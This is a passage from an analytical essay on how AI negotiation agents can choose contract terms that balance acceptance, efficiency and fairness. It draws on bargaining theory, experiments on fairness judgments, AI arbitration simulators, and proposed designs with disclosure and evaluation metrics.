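An agent would also propose the deal in the last column if it started from equal entitlements and then made sure everyone got at least as much as their real alternative. Someone who thinks power shouldn't count could therefore recommend the same draft as someone who only wants to predict how patient bargainers will behave. In practice, the agent should offer the supplier slightly more than 90, since a supplier that gets exactly 90 gains nothing by accepting.

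The principle depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two reasons. Bargainers may be impatient, as in the example above, or they may fear that something will end the talks before they agree. Both models lead to a Nash solution, but each needs its own disagreement point. If the main danger is a breakdown that sends each side to its outside option, those options are the natural disagreement point, and a supplier that can get 60 elsewhere has an advantage even though it would rather make the deal.

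A company that runs a proposal-generating agent partly controls which model applies. If the agent sends one final draft and the parties go elsewhere after a refusal, they compare the draft with their outside options. If they can ask for a second draft or keep talking, a refusal need not lead to a breakdown, and the case for treating outside options only as floors is stronger.

### Experiments on floors and felt entitlements

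The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported treating outside options as a floor over the usual method of splitting the surplus. *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, by Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, repeated the test with more extreme outside options, which some participants received at random and others earned in a competition. An option affected the division only if it was better than the deal the participant would otherwise have got, and it made no difference whether the participant had earned it.

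Earned contributions had a different effect. In this part of the experiment, each participant brought resources to the bargain that were worth nothing outside it, much like special tools that a supplier buys for one customer. Standard theory predicts that such contributions won't affect the split, because they don't give anyone a better alternative. But people who made the first offer got a larger share if they had earned the right to contribute more than their partner. Responders who had contributed more didn't, and contributions assigned at random had no effect.

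Brekke and colleagues expected loss aversion to produce a stronger pattern. In their model, each person treats the share they contributed as a reference point and feels any shortfall as a loss. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and both sides are very patient, each side would get the share it contributed, as long as each contributed at least about 31%. A supplier that put in 60% of the resources would get 96 of the 160. The results only partly matched this prediction, but they suggest that parties bring their own normative baselines to a negotiation. An agent that proposes 80 each may offend a supplier that has just paid for the tools, even if the supplier has no better offer.

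*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and agreements were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, when the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behavior tended to differ more too.

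The prediction also depends on details of the procedure. Brekke and colleagues let a player leave only when answering an offer, and they note that there may be many possible outcomes if players can also leave after the other side rejects their offer. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* finds that results also change when only one side has an alternative. So an agent can't justify 80 and 80 just by claiming that rational bargainers would always agree to that split.

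### Do people think power should count?

Le Pargneux and Cushman asked 3,025 people in the United States to judge small disputes between other people. In one story, two men share a canoe that will tip over unless one of them jumps into the cold water. One man has expensive camera equipment aboard, and the other has only a lunch bag. Participants rated how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to jump, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate).

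The man with the lunch bag has more bargaining power because he has less to lose. Across seven such stories, participants rated a request from the stronger party 60 on average and the same request from the weaker party 42. When one person refused to do the unpleasant task and the other did it instead, the average was 53 if the stronger party refused and 32 if the weaker party did.

In most of these stories, one person had more at stake than the other. The supplier's advantage in the unequal case is instead a better alternative, which Le Pargneux and Cushman tested separately. In one of their stories, Brian and George both want a business deal, and one of them has to spend a day traveling to the other's office. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, while George's company would be at risk without this one. Across the stories about alternatives, bargaining power made little difference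 to how people rated requests, with an average of 54.3 for the stronger party and 52.0 for the weaker one. It made more difference for refusals, which averaged 39.9 for the stronger party and 32.9 for the weaker one, but people didn't quite approve of even the stronger party's refusal, since 50 was the neutral point on the scale.

How much weaker someone was hardly affected the ratings. In a further experiment, Le Pargneux and Cushman varied what the weaker person stood to lose, for example a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. The average rating of that person's refusal stayed between 31 and 33. If people judged by something like the formula for equal gains, the ratings should have fallen steadily as the person's position weakened.

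Dividing money lets people express their view more exactly. In *Hard bargains and even splits*, 6,304 people in nine countries chose the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two others. When the split required an agreement, their answers closely followed the parties' bargaining power, and bargaining theory predicted them quite precisely. When a donor decided alone, people preferred equal shares or gave more to the disadvantaged person. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) found the same reversal between a donation and two kinds of negotiation, one take-it-or-leave-it and one in which the parties could trade with someone else.

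The supplier and the buyer create the 160 only if both agree, so these results suggest that many outsiders would accept a larger share for the supplier. An agent that divides a government grant between two firms is more like the donor, and people might expect it to help the weaker firm.

This is useful for predicting complaints, but it can't show who is right. All the participants in Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments judged imaginary cases in which they had nothing at stake. People may also approve of arrangements that keep weak parties weak. The Psychologist quotes Le Pargneux and Cushman's warning that reducing inequality may require people to go against some of their moral intuitions.

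### Paying for alternatives that nobody uses

Rewarding outside options gives the parties a reason to spend money on them. For example, a publisher might keep its own printing presses on standby, even if it never uses them, to make its threat to leave its printer believable and get better terms.

Suppose the supplier in the unequal case can spend 10 to raise its outside option from 60 to 90, and the buyer can spend 10 to raise its own from 20 to 50. The agent proposes equal gains over real outside options. After subtracting what they spent, they end up with the following amounts:

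| Who invests | Supplier | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Only the supplier | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Only the buyer | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| Both | 90 | 50 | 140 |

Each gains 5 by investing, whatever the other does. If both invest, the agent proposes the same 100 and 60 as before, and each has wasted 10. The agent's rule has created a prisoner's dilemma. The deal is still Pareto-efficient, so a company that checks only the signed terms would miss the loss.

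If the agent treats outside options as floors, neither investment pays. The supplier would spend 10 to raise its payoff from 80 to 90, and the buyer's alternative of 50 would not affect its payoff. But floors can make larger investments more attractive. Suppose the supplier could spend 20 to raise its outside option from 60 to 110. If the agent splits the surplus, the supplier's payoff rises from 100 to 125, a net gain of 5. With floors, it rises from 80 to 110, a net gain of 10. This is because, once the supplier's option exceeds 80, each further increase of 1 raises its payoff by 1 with floors, but by only half as much when the agent splits the surplus.

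Some of this spending is useful. A supplier that looks for other customers may find one it can serve better, and a buyer with a second source of parts is safer if the first one fails. The spending is wasteful when a party pays for an alternative only to improve its bargaining position. An agent usually can't tell from a competing quote which kind of spending produced it.

A purely normative baseline removes this incentive as long as the parties still sign, because a better alternative no longer changes the draft. But if each extra 10 of recognized entitlement is worth 5 in every contract, suppliers have a reason to lobby for favorable rules and to hire experts who testify that their claims are larger. That can be wasteful too, although the other side can at least answer an argument about entitlements.

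### When the law sets the baseline

In many disputes, the law already provides an entitlement that the agent can use. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser showed in 1979 how legal entitlements shape private settlements. Even people who never go to court consider what a court would give them when they bargain.

A legal entitlement isn't the same as an outside option, because it costs money to enforce. That is why an equal split of the savings gave the injured worker only 90 of an expected award of 100, with trial costs of 30 for the worker and 10 for the company. An agent could instead take the award itself as the baseline and leave the legal costs out:

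| Reference point | Worker | Company | Proposed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a trial would really leave them with | 70 | −110 | 90 |
| What the law awards | 100 | −100 | 100 |

The worker now gets the full 100. The company pays 10 more than under the first draft but still saves its own legal costs of 10, so it should be willing to sign, though only just. In this case, using a normative baseline addresses Fiss's complaint that poorer parties settle for less because they lack money.

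It works only if the worker could sue. If the worker can't afford a trial and the company knows this, the company's real alternative is to pay nothing, so it will refuse 100 and would also refuse 20. The agent can improve the worker's real option by telling them about legal aid or a lawyer who charges only after a win, but it can't make the company honor an entitlement that nobody will enforce.

Legal baselines can also be wrong or out of date, and many laws only set a minimum. A statute that guarantees the buyer terms worth 40 may not specify how to divide the gains above that, so using 40 as the buyer's reference point is an interpretation of the law. Combined with the supplier's real option of 60, it would give the supplier 90 and the buyer 70. If the agent instead treats 40 as a floor, the law changes nothing, because the buyer already gets more than 40 under both the 100/60 and the 80/80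 split.

### The Resolution Simulator

Using a court's or an arbitrator's likely decision as a baseline requires predicting it. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026), a large private provider of arbitration and mediation, announced a tool that comes close to doing this. The Resolution Simulator produces a nonbinding decision that illustrates how an arbitrator might rule. At first it covered only construction disputes that arbitrators decide from documents alone. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page later gave August as the launch date for commercial as well as construction cases.

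It works in four steps:

1. A party uploads the claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system identifies the issues and summarizes them, and the party corrects the summaries.
3. The system analyzes the dispute issue by issue, with references to the documents.
4. It writes a simulated decision with reasons.

The simulator uses the same reasoning as the association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts real awards for a human arbitrator to review and revise, but no human arbitrator checks the simulator's decisions. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, and in May 2026 the system handled only two-party cases with claims of up to $25,000.

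The simulator doesn't yet give the parties a shared baseline, because only one party uses it and submits the arguments for both sides. The association presents the result as help with negotiation strategy. Even an honest user may state the other side's case badly or lack the other side's best documents. If each side runs its own simulation, they may get different predictions.

That can prevent a settlement. Suppose the worker's simulation predicts an award of 125 and the company's predicts 75. After legal costs of 30, the worker expects 95 from a trial and won't settle for less. The company expects to lose 85, including its own costs of 10, and won't pay more. They go to trial and spend 40, although both would have gained by settling for 100 if they had shared the same forecast. In general, they can settle only if

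worker's predicted award − company's predicted award ≤ combined legal costs

The gap of 50 exceeds the combined costs of 40, which leaves no room for a settlement. Other AI tools may already be having a similar effect. Lawyers told Law360 (*How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*) that clients who use AI often get unrealistic expectations about their claims, which makes cases harder to settle.

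A neutral agent could run one simulation on documents from both sides and show the result to both. But the most likely outcome can differ from the value of a party's outside option. Suppose an arbitrator has a 60% chance of awarding a supplier 100 and a 40% chance of awarding it nothing. A simulation that gives the most likely outcome would award 100, but the average award is 60. To estimate a risk-neutral party's outside option, the agent should use the average and subtract that party's costs.

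The average may not be the right normative baseline either. Perhaps the supplier is clearly entitled to 100, and the 40% reflects only the chance that an arbitrator makes a mistake. Or perhaps the contract is so vague that both readings are reasonable, and 60 is a fair summary of the supplier's claim. A forecast of rulings can't distinguish these cases by itself. It also reflects the habits of past arbitrators, including any tendency to favor one kind of party, so it may repeat the unfairness that a normative baseline is supposed to correct.

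### Who may set a baseline where no law does

No statute specifies how the supplier and the buyer should divide the 160. The company that runs the agent could choose a baseline for them, but Stulberg's question about authority applies fully here. The company may also have a stake in the choice. If large suppliers pay most of its fees, it has a reason to conclude that real outside options are the proper reference point.

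Measuring gains from the previous contract preserves any advantage one side had when it was signed, even though both sides agreed to it and even after the reason for the advantage has disappeared. Suppose the old contract gave the supplier 100 and the buyer 20. Equal gains of 20 each would now give them 120 and 40. The supplier would still be 80 ahead, as it would be after any number of renewals on this basis.

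An industry association could publish a standard for its members. Each pair of firms would then not have to argue about fairness, and a buyer could check whether the agent had followed the standard. But the association may mainly represent its largest members, and competition law may limit what rival firms can agree on.

The parties have the best claim to choose the baseline, because the contract is theirs and their consent gives the agent an authority it otherwise lacks. But they can work out who benefits from each baseline. In the unequal case, the supplier will argue for real options and the buyer for equal entitlements. They are more likely to agree if they choose before they know what their alternatives will be, for instance at the start of a long relationship in which either could later have the stronger bargaining position. This only partly resembles a veil of ignorance, because a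 supplier that dominates its market already knows it will usually have the better alternatives.

If the parties can't agree on a reference point and no law specifies one, the agent has to use a default, and none is neutral. Starting from real outside options favors the side that can more easily leave, while starting from equal claims favors the other side. As with the choice of formula, the company should publish its default in advance, along with the evidence that would change it, such as a statute, an earlier promise or proof that one side damaged the other's alternatives.

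The agent can also tell the parties how much is at stake in their disagreement over the reference point. In the unequal case, the choice between real options and equal entitlements moves 20 from one side to the other, but if they fail to agree, they lose 80 between them. The supplier would still gain 20 from the draft it likes less, and the buyer would still gain 40 from the draft the buyer likes less.

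## Ways to combine acceptance, efficiency and fairness in one agent

A fair baseline doesn't help the buyer if the supplier refuses the draft, and a draft that both sides sign can still waste value. A company that cares about all three targets needs a rule for what its agent should do when they conflict. The agent could add the targets into a single score, set a minimum for acceptance and choose by fairness among the deals that meet it, offer several efficient deals for the parties to choose from, or get one deal signed and then try to improve it.

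In the formulas below, x is a draft, v1(x) and v2(x) are its values to the supplier and the buyer, and P(x) is the predicted probability that both accept it.

### A weighted sum

The agent can give each draft one overall score:

score(x) = a × P(x) + e × E(x) + f × F(x)

E(x) is the draft's joint value as a share of the maximum, F(x) is the smaller side's gain divided by the larger side's, and a, e and f are weights the company chooses. The advantage is that the agent can rank every draft and give up a little fairness for a much better chance of agreement.

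But a weighted average can favor a draft that scores zero on one target if it scores well on the other two. Suppose the supplier can get 90 elsewhere, the company measures fairness from equal entitlements of 30, and the three weights are equal. A draft worth 80 to each side scores 1 for efficiency, 1 for fairness and 0 for acceptance, an average of 0.67. A draft worth 115 to the supplier and 45 to the company also scores 1 for efficiency and might have a 70% chance of acceptance, but it scores only 0.18 for fairness. Its average is 0.63, so the agent proposes the first draft, even though the supplier is certain to refuse it.

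Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe a similar flaw in how researchers grade algorithms that serve several decision-makers. Averaging the parties' scores can hide a poor result for one party behind an excellent result for another. Zhao and colleagues multiply the scores instead, and penalize solutions that require a bigger concession than a party would tolerate. Multiplying the three targets would also rule out the hopeless draft above. However, *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if one person's value is zero, the whole product is zero. In a large group, one wrong figure could decide the outcome.

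A weighted sum can also push the result to an extreme. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulate a mediator that suggests a compromise text to two groups. The mediator minimizes the sum of the text's distances from the groups' positions, weighted by group size. With plain distances, the sum is smallest at the larger group's own position, even if that group has only one more member. They write that in ordinary space the minimum is the weighted average of the two positions, but that is true only of squared distances. The same problem arises with payoffs when the parties can make side payments. An agent that put 51% of the weight on the supplier's payoff and 49% on the buyer's would move every possible dollar to the supplier.

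The company can prevent this by making each extra dollar count for less as a party's gain grows. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a standard formula with a single setting, α. For gains of s and b, it is

welfare = s^(1−α) / (1−α) + b^(1−α) / (1−α)

When α is 1, logarithms replace the two terms and the result is the Nash solution. A higher α gives more weight to the smaller gain. In the unequal case without side payments, the supplier and the buyer get 80 each when α is 1, while the supplier gets 83.3 and the buyer 66.7 when α is 2. As α rises further, the deal approaches the egalitarian solution of 88 and 48. The company has one number to publish and defend instead of separate weights for efficiency and fairness, but it must still handle acceptance separately.

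### Acceptance as a minimum

The agent can instead treat the outside options and efficiency as requirements and use fairness to choose among the deals that meet them. If o1 and o2 are the outside options, it chooses x to

make F(x) as large as possible, subject to v1(x) ≥ o1, v2(x) ≥ o2 and v1(x) + v2(x) = 160

In the unequal case, with side payments allowed, the agent would work as follows:

1. It drops every deal worth less than 60 to the supplier or less than 20 to the buyer.
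2. It keeps only deals with the full joint value of 160. The supplier can now get anything from 60 to 140.
3. It divides the gains by the baseline that the company has announced. Real outside options give 100 and 60, while equal entitlements give 80 and 80.
4. It checks the predicted chance that both sides accept, which is 0.27 for the first deal and 0.20 for the second if their reservation values are spread as in the earlier example.

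| Result | 100 and 60 | 80 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements per 1,000 proposals | 267 | 200 |
| Supplier's average surplus per proposal | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Buyer's average surplus per proposal | 10.7 | 12.0 |

With the normative baseline, the agent gets 67 fewer agreements per 1,000 proposals, a drop of a quarter. Each lost deal would have created a surplus of 80, so the average loss is 5.3 per proposal. Suppliers lose more than this, while buyers gain slightly because their better terms more than make up for the lost agreements.

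Whether fairness reduces the number of agreements depends on what suppliers will accept. If every supplier would accept anything above 60, the deal worth 80 to each would succeed 60% of the time and the other deal only 40%, so the normative baseline would increase the number of agreements. A company therefore shouldn't assume that fairness leads to fewer deals until it has measured the effect.

The company can also limit how much fairness reduces the chance of acceptance by setting a minimum for that chance. If the minimum is 25%, the agent can't propose 80 and 80, and the closest deal it can propose is 90 for the supplier and 70 for the buyer. The company should present this deal as a compromise between the two baselines, not as the fair division.

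This design's main strength is that the agent can't sacrifice joint value or knowingly leave a party worse off to make the gains more equal. It typically fails when the agent has the wrong value for a party's outside option. If a buyer who could get 20 elsewhere claims 110 and the agent believes it, the two outside options add up to 170. No deal passes the test, and the agent abandons a negotiation that could have created a surplus of 80.

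### Systems with a built-in fairness target

Researchers have built systems that aim for fair outcomes, though mostly without testing whether people accept them. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, used a search method called LGM-Zero to sell a used car. The seller couldn't go below $12,500 and the buyer couldn't go above $13,500, so a price of $13,000 would split the $1,000 surplus equally. At each turn, a language model suggested five offers, and the program explored how the talks might continue after each one. A neural network trained on simulated bargaining estimated how good each position was. The reward was the smaller of the two sides' gains, but this counted as a penalty if the seller got less than the equal split. The program therefore bargained for the seller while aiming for an equal split, and its reward favored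 errors that benefited the seller.

In 100 simulated sales by a fairness-driven program to GPT-4, the two sides' gains differed by an average of 12% of the surplus, compared with 57% when GPT-4 was also the seller. Thirty people then bargained with both programs. The average difference was 30% with the fairness-driven program and 61% with GPT-4, or splits of about 65 to 35 and 80 to 20. The participants rated the two programs about equally for negotiating skill and human-likeness. The survey had no question about whether they thought the deals were fair.

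The human test can't show how the fairness target affected the agreement rate, because Shea and Yu removed conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable deal. All of those conversations were with GPT-4, so removing them may have hidden an advantage of the fairer program. They also removed conversations in which their own program misread or misstated a price. On its last turn, the program offers to sell for just $100 above its minimum, so a buyer who knew this could wait and take $900 of the $1,000.

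Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the same idea to group statements. Their system writes a statement one word or part of a word at a time. A language model estimates how likely each continuation would be if a given participant were writing, based on that participant's stated opinion. The system keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step and judges each by the participant it fits worst:

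choose the statement X that makes the lowest of log p1(X), log p2(X), … as high as possible

p1(X) is the model's probability of the whole statement given the first participant's opinion, and so on for the others. This search aims at egalitarian welfare, the welfare of the worst-off participant. To compare methods, Blair and Larson measured perplexity, which is lower when the fit is closer. A perplexity of about 3 means the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely words.

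| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Search that keeps four partial statements | 2.87 |
| Search that looks four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, version that prompts a standard model | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

These results cover only three questions, and the test favored the search methods because the same model guided the search and graded the statements. In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements of six methods on behalf of each participant. The worst rank from any participant, where lower is better, averaged 5.07 for the search that keeps four partial statements and 5.40 for the Habermas Machine procedure, so the search lost most of its lead. Writing 50 complete statements and keeping the one that best fitted the worst-off participant averaged 3.33, much better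 than either.

The better results for the worst-off participant are language models' predictions, since no people judged these statements. Blair and Larson compared their model's scores with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, but the correlation was fairly low. By contrast, real participants endorsed statements produced by the original Habermas Machine.

Blair and Larson also propose choosing a statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximize Nash welfare, the product of the participants' expected scores. This guarantees that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off without making others worse off. They tested the guarantee only on small artificial examples. A lottery would also be hard to use for contracts, since few suppliers would agree to a random delivery date.

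### A menu of efficient deals

An agent that doesn't know what the parties will accept can offer them several efficient deals. Let M be the menu, and let r1 and r2 be the parties' reservation values. The agent chooses M to maximize

the probability that some deal x in M has v1(x) ≥ r1 and v2(x) ≥ r2

Each party privately marks the deals it would sign. If they have marked more than one deal in common, a rule announced in advance picks one. With the reservation values used for the 0.27 and 0.20, honest marking would have these results:

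| Deals on the menu (supplier and buyer) | Chance that at least one suits both |
|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 27% |
| 80 and 80, 100 and 60 | 33% |
| 80 and 80, 100 and 60, 120 and 40 | 40% |
| Every efficient deal | 50% |

A menu can therefore almost double the agreement rate without reducing the joint value of the deals. But the parties may not mark honestly. A supplier that would accept all three deals in the third row has a reason to mark only the one that gives it 120. If every supplier does this, the chance of agreement falls from 40% to 20%, which is worse than sending a single draft worth 100 and 60.

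The agent also shouldn't judge a menu by how much each party likes its favorite deal. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines a set of options as being worth as much to a person as the best option in it. This makes sense when each person can choose separately, but a supplier and a buyer have to sign the same contract. A menu might have one deal worth 135 to the supplier and 25 to the buyer, and another worth 65 to the supplier and 95 to the buyer. Each party values one of the deals highly, but the chance that they agree on either is only 11%.

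In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to protect minorities when choosing from a menu of statements. They criticize the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, which asks participants to rank four statements, because it can override a minority. If a system writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under their alternative, a group can block a statement if the share of options that all its members prefer to that statement is larger than the share of people outside the group. A minority of 30% can therefore block the insult, because its members all prefer 99% of the options to it and 70% of people are outside the group.

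With two parties, each can block a deal if it prefers more than half of the menu to that deal. Suppose the menu has five efficient deals that give the supplier 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. The supplier blocks the two lowest and the buyer blocks the two highest, which leaves the deal that gives the supplier 100 and the buyer 60. If the five deals give the supplier 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 instead, the remaining deal gives each party 80. The design's typical failure is that whoever writes the menu can choose the outcome while appearing to leave the decision to the parties. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the options must come from a source that people broadly accept. They tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people.

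Letting the parties add their own drafts would limit this power. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss issues on behalf of their users, and each agent can write candidate statements as well as rank them. Two language models judged whether the winning statements represented the users better than a simple baseline did. Statements from the users' agents beat the baseline 62% of the time according to one judge and 93% according to the other, while statements from a menu written by the system beat it 24% and 36% of the time. The comparison covered ten discussions, no people rated the results, and the agents had had weeks to write and rank their statements.

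However, the most representative statements were vague. The two judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. A company that lets the parties write drafts should therefore require each draft to state a price, a payment date and a delivery date.

### A signed deal with an optional improvement

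The agent can also postpone efficiency until it has an agreement, as in Raiffa's post-settlement procedure. It first gets both sides to accept a deal x. Then it looks for a deal y that

makes v1(y) + v2(y) as large as possible, subject to v1(y) ≥ v1(x) and v2(y) ≥ v2(x)

and divides the extra value equally. The strength of this design is that a refusal leaves the first deal in force.

The weakness is that the first deal becomes the reference point for the second. In the unequal case, suppose the supplier bargains hard and the two parties sign a midway split with a payment of 29, which gives the supplier 79 and the buyer 21. The improvement adds 30 to each side, so they end up with 109 and 51. An equal division of the gains over their outside options would have given them 100 and 60. Since every dollar won in the first round carries over into the final deal, each party has a strong reason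 to fight over the first deal.

People may also ignore the second round. On the Habermolt site, users can correct what their agents have said, and a weekly email asks them to review one of their agent's recent actions. Low and colleagues report that of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Companies have more at stake in a contract than these users had in a discussion, but the agent should still send the improved draft automatically instead of waiting for a party to ask for it.

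### What the parties need to know

A party can't judge whether its consent is informed unless it knows how the agent chose the terms. With any of these designs, the agent should say that an AI system wrote the draft, and show each party the preferences and outside option it has recorded for that party. The rest depends on the design:

| Design | What to disclose before the parties answer |
|---|---|
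| Weighted sum | The weights, and the draft's score on each target |
| Acceptance as a minimum | The baseline, any required chance of acceptance, and what the main alternative baseline would give |
| Menu | Who wrote the deals, how the agent selected them, and how it picks one if several suit both sides |
| Optional improvement | That a second round will follow, how it divides the extra value, and that refusing leaves the first deal in force |

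The timing matters especially for the optional improvement. If only the supplier knows about the second round in advance, it can bargain harder over the first deal because it knows its advantage will carry over.

Disclosing a fairness score could reveal confidential information about how much the other side gains, so the parties should agree at the start which figures the agent may share. If they keep payoffs secret, an independent auditor can check that the agent applied its stated rule correctly.

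### Measuring the results together

A company that reports only one result can make a poor design look good. It should report at least four:

- *Agreement rate*: signed deals as a share of all negotiations, including those in which the agent found nothing to propose.
- *Share of joint value*: the joint value of signed deals as a percentage of the best possible.
- *Division of surplus*: each side's average gain over its verified outside option, for signed deals and for all proposals.
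- *Satisfaction after full disclosure*: how each party rates the deal once it has seen both payoffs, or as much about them as the parties agreed to share, and the terms the agent could have proposed instead.

The two deals compared earlier, a 100–60 split and an 80–80 split, have the same share of joint value. Only the agreement rate and the division of surplus show what is lost by using the normative baseline. For negotiations with more than two parties, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes two ideal outcomes, the one with the highest total payoff and the one with the highest product of payoffs. A deal that gives one party almost nothing can come close to the first but fall far short of the second.

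Reports of an agent's average performance should also include its worst results. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) describes a program that learns to divide indivisible items among several people. On average, it achieved about 96% of the highest possible total value and almost 97% of the highest possible Nash welfare. Its Nash welfare stayed at or above 91% of the maximum in every configuration tested, while one competing method's dropped to 39%. A company whose agent drafts thousands of contracts could also report results for the worst-served tenth of buyers and suppliers.

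Evaluators should ask people about satisfaction and fairness separately. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), 284 people rated recommendations made for groups. When a language model chose the method for combining the members' preferences, the recommendations had the highest average ratings for fairness and consensus, but one fixed method scored slightly higher on satisfaction (0.70 compared with 0.68). An evaluator who asked only about satisfaction would have had no reason to use the language model.

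The company should ask these questions after disclosure, because earlier ratings may depend on what the parties didn't know. In Hale and Gratch's mediation experiment, sellers gave their impressions before they learned that the buyer was an AI system. A company could ask both before and after revealing both payoffs. If satisfaction falls sharply, some parties probably accepted terms they would have refused with full information. The company should also ask the parties that refused, since those that signed are more likely to be satisfied with the agent's proposal.
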